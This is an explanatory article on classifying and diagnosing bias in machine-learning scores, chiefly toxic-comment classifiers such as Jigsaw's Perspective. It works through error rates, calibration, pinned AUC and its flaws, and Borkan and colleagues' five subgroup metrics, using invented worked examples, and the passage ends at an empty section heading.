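# Classifying and diagnosing bias in machine learning models

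## What bias in a model's output means

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules someone wrote by hand. Engineers feed a learning procedure many past cases with the right answers, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. Websites use such models to find abusive comments, police forces to match faces, hospitals to read X-rays, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most people call a model biased when it systematically treats one group of people differently from others and the difference is hard to justify.

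That definition covers several kinds of fault. The model may sort one group's cases less reliably, give the whole group scores that are too high, or make more mistakes about the group at one setting but not another. These faults show up in different measurements, and a model can have one without the others.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a website uses a model to find toxic comments, meaning comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The model gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the comment is toxic. Human readers have also labeled each comment as toxic or not, and their labels are treated as correct. The table below lists thirty invented comments in order of score. Ten of them mention a religious minority and form the subgroup. The other twenty form the background set, meaning all test cases outside the subgroup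 being examined.

| Score | Background, toxic | Background, harmless | Subgroup, toxic | Subgroup, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a group's cases that are truly positive, here truly toxic. It is 50% in the background set and 40% in the subgroup.

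Suppose the site removes every comment that scores above 0.5. This cut-off, called the threshold, turns scores into yes-or-no decisions with four possible outcomes. A toxic comment is a true positive if the site removes it and a false negative if the site keeps it. A harmless comment is a false positive if removed and a true negative if kept. The background set has 7 true positives, 3 false positives, 3 false negatives and 7 true negatives. The subgroup has 4 true positives, 4 false positives, 0 false negatives and 2 true negatives. The usual rates are all calculated from these counts.

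| Measure | Definition | Background | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions out of all comments | 70% | 60% |
| Share removed | removed comments out of all comments | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | removed comments out of all harmless ones | 30% | 67% |
| True positive rate | removed comments out of all toxic ones | 70% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | toxic comments out of all removed ones | 70% | 50% |

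The false positive rate is calculated over the harmless comments and the true positive rate over the toxic ones. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, associate these rates with the point of view of the people whom a model judges. Someone who has written a harmless comment about the minority wants to know how likely it is to be removed. The probability is 67%, against 30% for a harmless comment about anything else. Positive predictive value is calculated over the removed comments and suits the point of view of the decision-maker. A moderator who reviews the removed comments about the minority will find that half were harmless. The share removed is calculated without regard to whether comments are toxic. Researchers have proposed equality between groups on each of these measures as a definition of fairness (equality in the share removed is called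 demographic parity). The definitions can give different results. The subgroup does much worse than the background set by its false positive rate but better by its true positive rate, since the model catches every toxic comment about the minority.

Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. With p for the prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it equals

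TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

In real data, p can differ widely between groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published 1.8 million online comments with human labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). About 8% of all the comments were toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality were. A model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% on both sets would have a positive predictive value of about 17% on the whole collection and 48% on the comments that mentioned homosexuality, solely because the proportion of toxic comments differs.

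A threshold discards information, because scores of 0.6 and 0.8 both lead to removal. Two further measures, calibration and score shift, use the scores themselves. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The invented model is perfectly calibrated on the background set. Three of the five comments at 0.6 are toxic, and the other rows fit just as well. In the subgroup, only two of the five comments at 0.6 are toxic. The average subgroup score is 0.62 and the prevalence is 0.40, so the model's scores for these comments are 0.22 too high on average. A score shift occurs when scores for one subgroup are systematically higher or lower than those for comparable background cases.

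The other measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The background set has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. The toxic comment scores higher in 65 of them and ties in 20, so the AUC is (65 + 10)/100 = 0.75. The subgroup has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in 14 and ties in 8, so the AUC is (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75.

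So the model ranks comments equally well within both groups, but its false positive rate on the subgroup is more than double its rate on the other group. Both can be true because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score in a group. The false positive rate also depends heavily on the threshold. If the site raised its threshold to 0.7, the rates would fall to 10% and 17%, and the gap between them would shrink from 37 percentage points to 7.

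### Three meanings of one word

Researchers who write about bias often do not explain what they mean by it. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from ten years of leading venues and found that 155 gave no working definition beyond a mathematical or technical one. Part of the problem is that the word already had two other meanings.

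In statistics, bias is systematic error in an estimate. Random error, by contrast, may distort a single result but balances out on average (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2022). A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one whose readings vary around the right weight is only noisy. Mitchell and colleagues note that, strictly, statisticians apply the term "bias" to an estimator, the procedure that produces the estimates, and not to data.

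Bias has a second technical sense in machine learning. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples exactly, and most of them do little more than memorise the examples and fail on new cases. A learner therefore needs a built-in preference for some functions over others, such as a restriction to straight lines. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980, and it is now usually called inductive bias. A model with too little inductive bias fits the noise in its examples, and one with too much fits neither the examples nor new cases. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys the uses of the word and notes that "bias in machine learning" used to mean mainly inductive bias.

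Most authors now use "bias" in the social sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave an early definition in 1996, describing biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Hellström and colleagues suggest the term "model bias" for bias in the finished model, to distinguish it from its causes.

The invented model is biased in both the social and the statistical sense because its systematic overestimates fall on one group. A model can also have one bias without the other. If it added 0.1 to everybody's score, it would have a statistical bias but treat the groups alike. Conversely, Mitchell and colleagues imagine data that record crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect unjust social conditions, including decisions about what counts as a crime, and a model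 that learned from the data would pass those conditions on. Inductive bias can also reduce social bias. Hellström and colleagues point out that an engineer can restrict the learner to functions with equal misclassification rates across groups, which strengthens the learner's built-in preferences in order to reduce one unwanted difference.

The social definition of bias includes the word "unfairly", and no formula determines what counts as unfair. A bank's lending model is meant to treat applicants differently, and a rule that rejects people with very low incomes has the same mathematical form as one that rejects an ethnic group. People object to the second rule for moral and legal reasons. Measurements can show how much outputs differ between groups, but deciding whether the difference is wrong requires a separate argument.

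### Pattern, origin and harm

There are at least three ways to classify biases. One is by the pattern in the outputs, meaning which group's scores or errors differ and how. Another is by the origin of the pattern, such as an unrepresentative sample or prejudiced labelling. The third is by the harm the pattern does to people.

The most common classification of harms comes from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An allocative (or allocational) harm arises when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, from a social group. A representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites a finding that an image search for "doctor" returned more pictures of men than of women. Such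 results can shape what people believe about who doctors are, even though the search itself does not deny anyone a job.

These classifications do not correspond neatly to one another. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers on the ethics of AI and linked each one to the system attribute it quantifies, the hazard that exists when that attribute is outside its acceptable range, and the harm that may follow. Demographic parity, for instance, concerns the distribution of outputs, and the hazard is an unequal distribution. With the same formula, the harm might be allocative, if the outputs are loan decisions, or representational, if they reinforce a stereotype.

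Differences in performance are especially hard to place in a taxonomy of harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) classified them as representational harms. The taxonomy that Rismani and colleagues adopted has a separate class for quality of service. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the name "capability fairness" and places them outside both allocational and representational harm, because they are easier to test than real-world outcomes and may lead to harm later. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a performance gap is a pattern, and the harm it does depends on where someone uses the model.

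Many published lists nevertheless mix patterns, origins and harms. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, divides bias into representational harm, allocational harm, data imbalance, proxy discrimination (where a model relies on a stand-in such as a postcode for a trait such as race) and algorithmic amplification. The first two are harms, and data imbalance is an origin. The removal of harmless comments about a minority could fit several of these entries at once, because it shuts people out of a discussion, marks their identity as offensive, and may well be caused by a shortage of harmless examples in the training data. An evaluator who accepted all of this would still not know whether to compute a false positive rate, an AUC or a calibration table. The taxonomy may work well enough for helping organisations put a price on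 risk, as Huwyler intended, but it cannot guide measurement because its entries do not specify patterns in the outputs.

Each class in a classification by pattern corresponds to something measurable. Hellström and colleagues list nine aspects of model bias, most of them with an equation that holds when the bias is absent. But such a list doesn't identify which pattern matters. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls a workplace door. A false positive lets in a stranger and harms the employer, while a false negative locks out an employee. An evaluator has to consider harm before choosing between those two error rates, and origin before trying to repair either. The classifications by pattern, harm and origin are therefore useful together, as long as they are kept separate.

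Research on bias in language technology often seems not to measure the harms that motivate it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing such harms. Some of the others studied stereotypes inside a model and assumed, without measuring, that these would lead to unfair treatment of, for example, job applicants.

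### From detection to diagnosis

The standard way to detect bias is a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a model's performance separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues show that an overall figure can hide poor performance on one group. If a test set has 90 cases from one group and 10 from another, a model that gets every case right in the larger group and every case wrong in the smaller one is still 90% accurate.

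Detection establishes that a gap exists, while diagnosis identifies what kind of gap it is and, if possible, what produced it. In the invented data, the accuracies of 70% and 60% show a gap but fit several explanations. The equal AUCs are evidence against a failure to tell toxic comments from harmless ones within the subgroup, and the calibration figures suggest a score shift. Subtracting a constant from the subgroup's scores can correct a shift, but it would not help a model that ordered the subgroup's comments at random. Here, subtracting 0.2 would restore calibration almost exactly and cut the false positive rate from 67% to 17%, though the model would then miss half of the subgroup's toxic comments.

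Finding the cause of a bias usually takes a test designed for that purpose. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which made more errors on Black speakers than on white speakers. These systems combine a model of sounds with a model of which words tend to follow one another, and either could have caused the gap. When the researchers had Black and white people say the same words, the gap remained, so the sound models were the likely cause.

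Both steps can go wrong. The invented subgroup is so small that one extra false positive moves the rate by 17 percentage points, which is why Barocas and colleagues recommend statistical methods that account for uncertainty. The labels are a more basic weakness. If the human readers were too quick to call comments about the minority toxic, a model that copied them would score well on every measure that assumes their labels are correct. Hellström and colleagues would say only that such a model is exactly as biased as the world its labels came from.

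Borkan and colleagues, who worked on a classifier for toxic comments at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, proposed five metrics in 2019 for diagnosing bias without setting a threshold. They showed how the metrics respond to a few hypothetical score patterns and warned that these patterns were not exhaustive. The last item in their list of further work was "a full taxonomy of different possible biases" and a systematic way of using the metrics to diagnose them. The taxonomy has to cover the ways in which outputs can go wrong, while the diagnostic method has to identify one class of bias from a set of measured values, which is possible only if different classes produce different measurements.

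## Why a single bias score failed for toxic-comment classifiers

In 2017 Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scored online comments for toxicity. Newspapers including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* used it to help moderate reader comments. Some of its early scores were plainly wrong. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) described how Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, typed in ways people might describe themselves and got high scores for being black, gay or deaf. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low, as *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) also reported. *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides by Vasserman about Jigsaw's work, gave the example of an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day, which scored 0.82.

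According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had tested the model and audited the labels in its training data before users found the false positives. A second audit then showed that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were correct, but the model had too few harmless comments about these groups to learn from.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the problem in a research classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly 10% of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in nine of those containing "black". A model trained on such data can reduce its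 training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

If the imbalance was the cause, correcting it should reduce the bias. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words, taken from Wikipedia articles. For each word, they added enough to bring the toxic share of comments containing it into line with the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because short ones were more often toxic. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen passages to another copy of the data. They then trained each version of the model ten times.

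They also needed a test to isolate the effect of single words. They wrote sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" and filled the gaps with about fifty identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term went into the same templates, so a difference in scores between two terms could only come from the terms themselves.

### Error rates at one threshold

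Dixon and colleagues first summarised the bias with error rates. Let FPR be the false positive rate on the whole template set and FPR_t the rate on the sentences that contain the term t. The false positive equality difference adds up the gaps over all terms, ignoring their direction:

False positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

The false negative equality difference is the same sum for false negative rates (the shares of toxic sentences that the model fails to mark as toxic). Both sums are zero if the model makes each kind of error equally often for every term.

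The rebalanced model's false positive sum was 29% lower than the original model's, while the control's was 5% higher than the original's. AUC on ordinary comments was almost the same for the original model (0.960) and the rebalanced model (0.959). These results are good evidence that the make-up of the training data caused much of the bias. It may not have caused all of the bias, since the rebalanced model's false positive rates still varied from term to term.

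However, calculating an error rate requires choosing a threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold where a model's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal, but a website might well choose another. Moving the threshold can shrink a gap in false positive rates without changing any scores, as in the invented data of the previous section. An equality difference therefore describes a model at only one threshold, and a different threshold could reverse a comparison between two models.

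Many users of such models sorted comments by score instead of applying a cut-off. Dixon and colleagues imagine a website where moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner than other harmless comments, which would be unfair to the people who wrote the others. The team wanted a measure of bias in the scores that would be useful however a website used them.

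### Pinned AUC

AUC doesn't require a threshold, but computing it separately for each subgroup may not reveal a shift in one subgroup's scores. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical model that gives much higher scores to comments containing "short" than to those containing "average" or "tall". The model's AUC is 0.93 within each of the three sets, because toxic comments still usually score higher than harmless ones with the same word. The AUC falls to 0.79 when all the comments are combined, which indicates a problem but doesn't identify the affected word.

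Their solution was pinned AUC. To calculate it for one term, an evaluator takes the test comments that contain the term, adds an equally large sample from the whole test set, and computes a single AUC on the combined comments. The general sample "pins" each subgroup to the same standard of comparison. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which correctly identifies "short" as the problem.

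Pinned AUC was also attractive because it gave one number per group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed short standard documents describing how well a model works and for whom. Its sample card for Perspective reported only one metric, pinned AUC.

### Four AUCs in one

An AUC is an average over pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. In the mixture, each comment can come from the subgroup or the general sample, so there are four kinds of pair. Suppose each half of the mixture has n comments, and the toxic share is p in the subgroup and q in the general sample. The subgroup then has np toxic and n(1 − p) harmless comments, and the general sample has nq and n(1 − q). The number of pairs of each kind is the product of the corresponding toxic and harmless counts.

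| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Number of pairs | AUC for "gay", original Perspective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Subgroup | n²p(1 − p) | 0.98 |
| General sample | Subgroup | n²q(1 − p) | 0.57 |
| Subgroup | General sample | n²p(1 − q) | 1.00 |
| General sample | General sample | n²q(1 − q) | 0.94 (assumed) |

Pinned AUC is the average of the four AUCs, weighted by these numbers of pairs. Writing A₁ to A₄ for the AUCs in the order of the table, it equals

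[p(1 − p)A₁ + q(1 − p)A₂ + p(1 − q)A₃ + q(1 − q)A₄] / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

Borkan and colleagues measured the first three values on the template sentences. The fourth is an assumption, close to the 0.95 that Dixon and colleagues' research classifier achieved on the whole template set. (The calculation also ignores the few subgroup sentences that end up in the general sample.)

Almost all of the bias appears in the value of 0.57, which means that a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than a toxic sentence about somebody else in roughly 43% of pairs. The other values are high because the model could still separate toxic from harmless sentences about gay people, and almost never scored a toxic one too low.

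The four AUCs depend on how the model scores toxic and harmless comments, but their weights depend only on p and q, which are properties of the test set. If half the comments in each part are toxic, every weight is one quarter and the pinned AUC is (0.98 + 0.57 + 1.00 + 0.94)/4 = 0.87. A different toxic share changes the weights and therefore the pinned AUC, even if the model stays the same.

### The same model on a skewed test set

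Dixon's own team, joined by Daniel Borkan, warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that pinned AUC can obscure biases unless the evaluator carefully controls the proportions of toxic and harmless comments in the test data.

Suppose that an evaluator removes half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set at random, so that two-thirds of the remaining "gay" sentences are toxic. With p at two-thirds and q at one half, the weight on the AUC of 0.57 above falls from 25% to 17%, while the weight on the 1.00 rises to 34%. Pinned AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.91, so the bias seems to shrink although the model is the same. The skew would also understate progress. Borkan and colleagues measured AUCs of 1.00, 0.84 and 1.00 on the first three kinds of pair for a later version of Perspective, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce this bias. If the fourth value is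 again 0.94, the later version's pinned AUC is about 0.07 higher than the original's on the balanced test set but only 0.05 higher on the skewed one.

Larger skews would have larger effects. The table below varies only the toxic share of the subgroup, with the four AUCs for "gay" held fixed and the general sample kept half toxic.

| Toxic share of "gay" sentences | Weight on the 0.57 | Pinned AUC |
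|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.87 |
| 67% | 17% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 6% | 0.95 |

In the last row the term would look slightly better than the general sample, whose own AUC is 0.94.

This criticism does not affect Dixon and colleagues' original results, because half the examples for every term in their template set were toxic. But real comments are much more complex than templates, and they are not balanced. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of real comments, 8% of all comments and 28% of those mentioning homosexuality are toxic. At those rates, the pairs that reveal the bias would have a weight of about 10%. If the four AUCs stayed as they were on the templates (on real comments they would probably differ), pinned AUC would be 0.94, the same as for the general sample, and would no longer show the bias. The metric is thus least sensitive to false positives for the groups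 that attract the most abuse, which are also the groups for which this kind of bias is most likely.

### Different biases with the same value

An evaluator could avoid the problem of composition by resampling each subgroup until half its comments were toxic, but pinned AUC would still combine faults that need different remedies. A hypothetical model with the opposite bias to Perspective's would score sentences containing "gay" too low. Two of Perspective's AUC values, 0.57 and 1.00, would be swapped, and the other two would be the same. On a balanced test set both models have a pinned AUC of 0.87, even though Perspective tends to suppress harmless comments about gay people and the other model tends to let abuse of them through. On the skewed test set Perspective scores 0.91 and the other model 0.83, but only the skew causes this difference.

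A single bias can also raise one AUC while lowering another, so that the two changes partly cancel out in pinned AUC. In the invented data of the previous section, the subgroup's scores are too high. This reduces the AUC for toxic background comments against harmless subgroup comments to 0.575, but raises the AUC for toxic subgroup comments against harmless background comments to 0.875. With background comments as the general sample, pinned AUC is 0.72, only slightly below the 0.75 that the model achieves within each group. Perspective's shift was easier to detect on the templates because the second AUC was already at its maximum and could not rise to offset a drop in the first.

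The same arithmetic applies outside comment moderation. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, independently derived a decomposition of AUC into within-group and cross-group parts. In one of their examples, a model of heart-disease risk had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. A man who developed the disease scored higher than a woman who did not in 79.5% of pairs, but a woman who developed it scored higher than a man who did not in only 73.7%. If doctors used the scores to decide whom to treat first, women who needed treatment would be more likely than men who needed it to be ranked behind someone of the other sex who did not.

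Comparisons between scoring methods can also reverse when the mix of groups changes. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, examined 35 methods for estimating whether a language model's answer was wrong, using 11,019 answers from four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method had the higher AUC on each of the four sets, but the other had the higher AUC on some mixture of them. Checking each set separately would not have revealed this, because the reversals came from pairing wrong answers from one set with correct answers from another.

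Chance alone can also make a fair model look biased on some single-number metrics. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) studied ABROCA, a metric popular in education research. It is the area between two groups' curves, each of which plots true positive rate against false positive rate at every threshold. In simulations where the two groups did not differ, the median value was 0.08 with 100 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000. The area cannot be negative, so random differences between the curves add to it instead of canceling out. Equality differences have the same defect because they also add up gaps regardless of direction.

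Borkan and colleagues, who warned that different types of bias could obscure one another in a single metric, replaced pinned AUC with five metrics later in 2019. Separate metrics let an evaluator see which comparisons went wrong, but the test data still influence the results. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently on groups whose data differ, so a gap in some metric need not mean that the model is at fault.

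## Seven patterns of bias in toxicity scores and five metrics to tell them apart

Pinned AUC averaged four comparisons into one number, but the five metrics Borkan and colleagues proposed later in 2019 keep such comparisons separate. An evaluator divides the test comments into four sets: toxic comments that mention the subgroup, harmless comments that mention it, toxic background comments and harmless background comments. Each metric compares two of these sets and depends only on how often a random comment from one scores higher than a random comment from the other.

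### Three AUCs and two equality gaps

Three of the metrics are AUCs that are also components of pinned AUC. They compare the scores of toxic comments with those of harmless ones, and should be close to 1. The other two, the Average Equality Gaps (AEGs), compare the scores of comments with the same label, and should be close to 0. In the table, P stands for probability, and a tie counts as half.

| Metric | Definition | Meaning of a bad value |
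|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(toxic subgroup comment scores higher than harmless subgroup comment) | Low: the model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(toxic background comment scores higher than harmless subgroup comment) | Low: harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(toxic subgroup comment scores higher than harmless background comment) | Low: toxic comments about the group score too low |
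| Positive AEG | ½ − P(toxic background comment scores higher than toxic subgroup comment) | Above 0: toxic comments about the group score higher than other toxic comments. Below 0: they score lower |
| Negative AEG | ½ − P(harmless background comment scores higher than harmless subgroup comment) | The same for harmless comments |

"Positive" and "negative" in these names refer to the labels, toxic and harmless, not to the sign of the value. The AEGs generalise a single-threshold measure, the gap between the true positive rates of the subgroup and the background set. If those rates were equal at every threshold, toxic comments from the two sets would have the same distribution of scores, and a random toxic subgroup comment would score higher than a random toxic background comment half of the time. The positive AEG is the actual probability of this minus one half. It is +0.5 if every toxic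 subgroup comment scores higher than every toxic background comment, and −0.5 in the opposite case.

The original paper also defines the positive AEG as an area between two curves, but that area has the opposite sign to the probability form in the table, which matches the published results. An AEG of zero means only that a comment from either set is equally likely to score higher, although the paper states that it means equal average scores. If every toxic background comment scored 0.5, while half of the toxic subgroup comments scored 0.1 and the other half 0.6, the positive AEG would be zero, but the average scores would be 0.50 for the background and 0.35 for the subgroup.

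Twelve invented comments are enough to calculate all five metrics by hand.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Subgroup | 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.9 |

Each metric is computed from 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of comments. Within the subgroup, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the Subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, because the toxic background comment at 0.6 scores lower than the harmless subgroup comment at 0.65. No harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless subgroup comment, so the negative AEG is +0.5. Among the toxic comments, the background comment scores higher in one of the nine pairs (0.8 against 0.75), so the positive AEG is ½ − 1/9, or +0.39.

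These values describe a model that separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly within each group but gives the subgroup higher scores. Suppose the site removes every comment that scores at least 0.6, or at least 0.7.

| Threshold | Harmless background comments removed | Harmless subgroup comments removed | Toxic background comments kept | Toxic subgroup comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
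| 0.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An evaluator who compared false positive rates would find a bias at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. No single threshold avoids both errors, because it would have to be above 0.65 and no higher than 0.6. Using 0.6 for the background and 0.7 for the subgroup would avoid both.

### The seven patterns

To see how the metrics respond to known faults, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven patterns of scores, lettered A to G, and calculated the five values for each.

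| Pattern in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small upward shift | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B: large upward shift | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: as B, but most subgroup comments are toxic | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: large downward shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E: poor separation of toxic from harmless | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
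| F: wider spread, no overlap of toxic and harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G: wider spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

An evaluator can start with the Subgroup AUC, which falls only in patterns E and G, where the model confuses toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about the group. The evaluator can then use the AEGs to distinguish E from G. In E, the AEGs move away from zero because toxic comments about the group score lower than other toxic comments and harmless ones score higher than other harmless comments, so the group's scores cluster towards the middle. In G, the scores spread out in both directions and the AEGs stay near zero.

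If the Subgroup AUC is high, the other metrics show whether the scores have shifted. A low BPSN AUC with positive AEGs indicates a large upward shift, and a low BNSP AUC with negative AEGs indicates a large downward shift. In pattern A, the shift almost never gives a harmless comment about the group a higher score than a toxic background comment, so only the AEGs show it clearly. A site could still choose one threshold that worked well for both groups, and Borkan and colleagues leave open whether such a shift is a harmful bias.

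Patterns B and C have identical values, even though the subgroup in C contains many more toxic comments. Every AUC and AEG compares one labeled set with another, so the sizes of the sets don't affect the result. This is the intended improvement on pinned AUC.

Lowering the subgroup's scores can correct a shift such as B, but no such adjustment will raise the Subgroup AUC in E. *proxymate* (2026), a work on correcting imperfect measurements, proves that no strictly increasing rescaling of a set of scores can change its AUC. Fixing pattern E requires retraining, new inputs or a different model.

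The AEGs are a poor measure of the size of a shift. If the harmless subgroup comments in the worked example had scored 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, barely above the background comments, the negative AEG would still have been +0.5. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) point out in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* that an AEG measures how likely one group's scores are to be higher, not how much higher they are, which places it between a bias metric and a significance test.

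### Faults that all five metrics miss

Pattern F has almost the same metric values as a model with no bias. Suppose the toxic comments score 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 in the background set and 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 in the subgroup. Suppose also that the harmless ones score 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 in the background set and 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 in the subgroup. Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. The subgroup's high scores balance its low ones, so both AEGs are 0. Yet a site with a threshold of 0.7 would keep a third of the toxic comments about the group and remove all other toxic comments. With a threshold of 0.3, it would remove a third of the harmless comments about the group and no other harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues recommend more sensitive metrics for uses where these differences matter.

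*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) showed that this weakness is general. Borkan and colleagues' metrics and several similar ones belong to a single family, and equal AUCs guarantee equal error rates only at some threshold that nobody knows in advance. In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants on how likely they are to repay. Creditworthy applicants from two groups are equally likely to score higher than someone who would default, but their scores are distributed differently, in a way that is not among the seven patterns. In the first group, most scores are above 0.8 and a few are much lower, while in the second they are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1. With a threshold of 0.85, the bank would reject 30% of creditworthy applicants from the first group and 60% from the second. The rates are equal at a threshold of 0.72, but the bank would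 then also lend to about a quarter of the people who would default.

Vogel and colleagues recommend comparing the groups at the thresholds that are likely to be used. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) proposes a related metric that adds up the gaps between two groups' score distributions over all thresholds, giving more weight to the thresholds that matter most. With all thresholds weighted equally, such a metric would be 0.09 instead of zero for the toxic comments in the example of pattern F, because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. However, chance differences also add up, as they do with ABROCA.

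The five metrics also cannot detect miscalibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave all five unchanged, although a comment with an 80% chance of being toxic would then score 0.08. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states formally that AUC is not "strictly proper", meaning a model can reach the best possible AUC without giving the true probabilities.

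Conversely, a perfectly calibrated model can appear to have a score shift. For example, a model might give only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and in both groups exactly 20% of the comments at 0.2 and 80% of those at 0.8 might be toxic. If half of the subgroup's comments but only a fifth of the background comments score 0.8, prevalence is 50% in the subgroup and 32% in the background set. The BPSN AUC is then 0.65, the BNSP AUC is 0.87, and the AEGs are +0.15 for toxic comments and +0.07 for harmless ones. These values suggest an upward shift. Lowering the subgroup's scores would reduce the apparent shift but would miscalibrate them. An evaluator therefore needs a calibration table as well as the five metrics before concluding that a model overestimates a group's toxicity.

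Attempts to reduce bias can improve one metric while worsening another. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested two training methods on eight identity groups. Both methods raised the BPSN AUC for every group, lowered the BNSP AUC for every group on which it could be measured, and left the Subgroup AUC unchanged. This is the pattern one would expect if training had lowered the groups' scores relative to the background. Both methods also affected calibration, which the AUCs don't measure. The method that gave some training examples extra weight roughly tripled the gap in calibration error between subgroup and background comments, to about 0.23 for comments that mentioned Black or white people. The other method eliminated the gap, but only by making the scores poorly calibrated for both kinds of comments.

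### Two versions of Perspective

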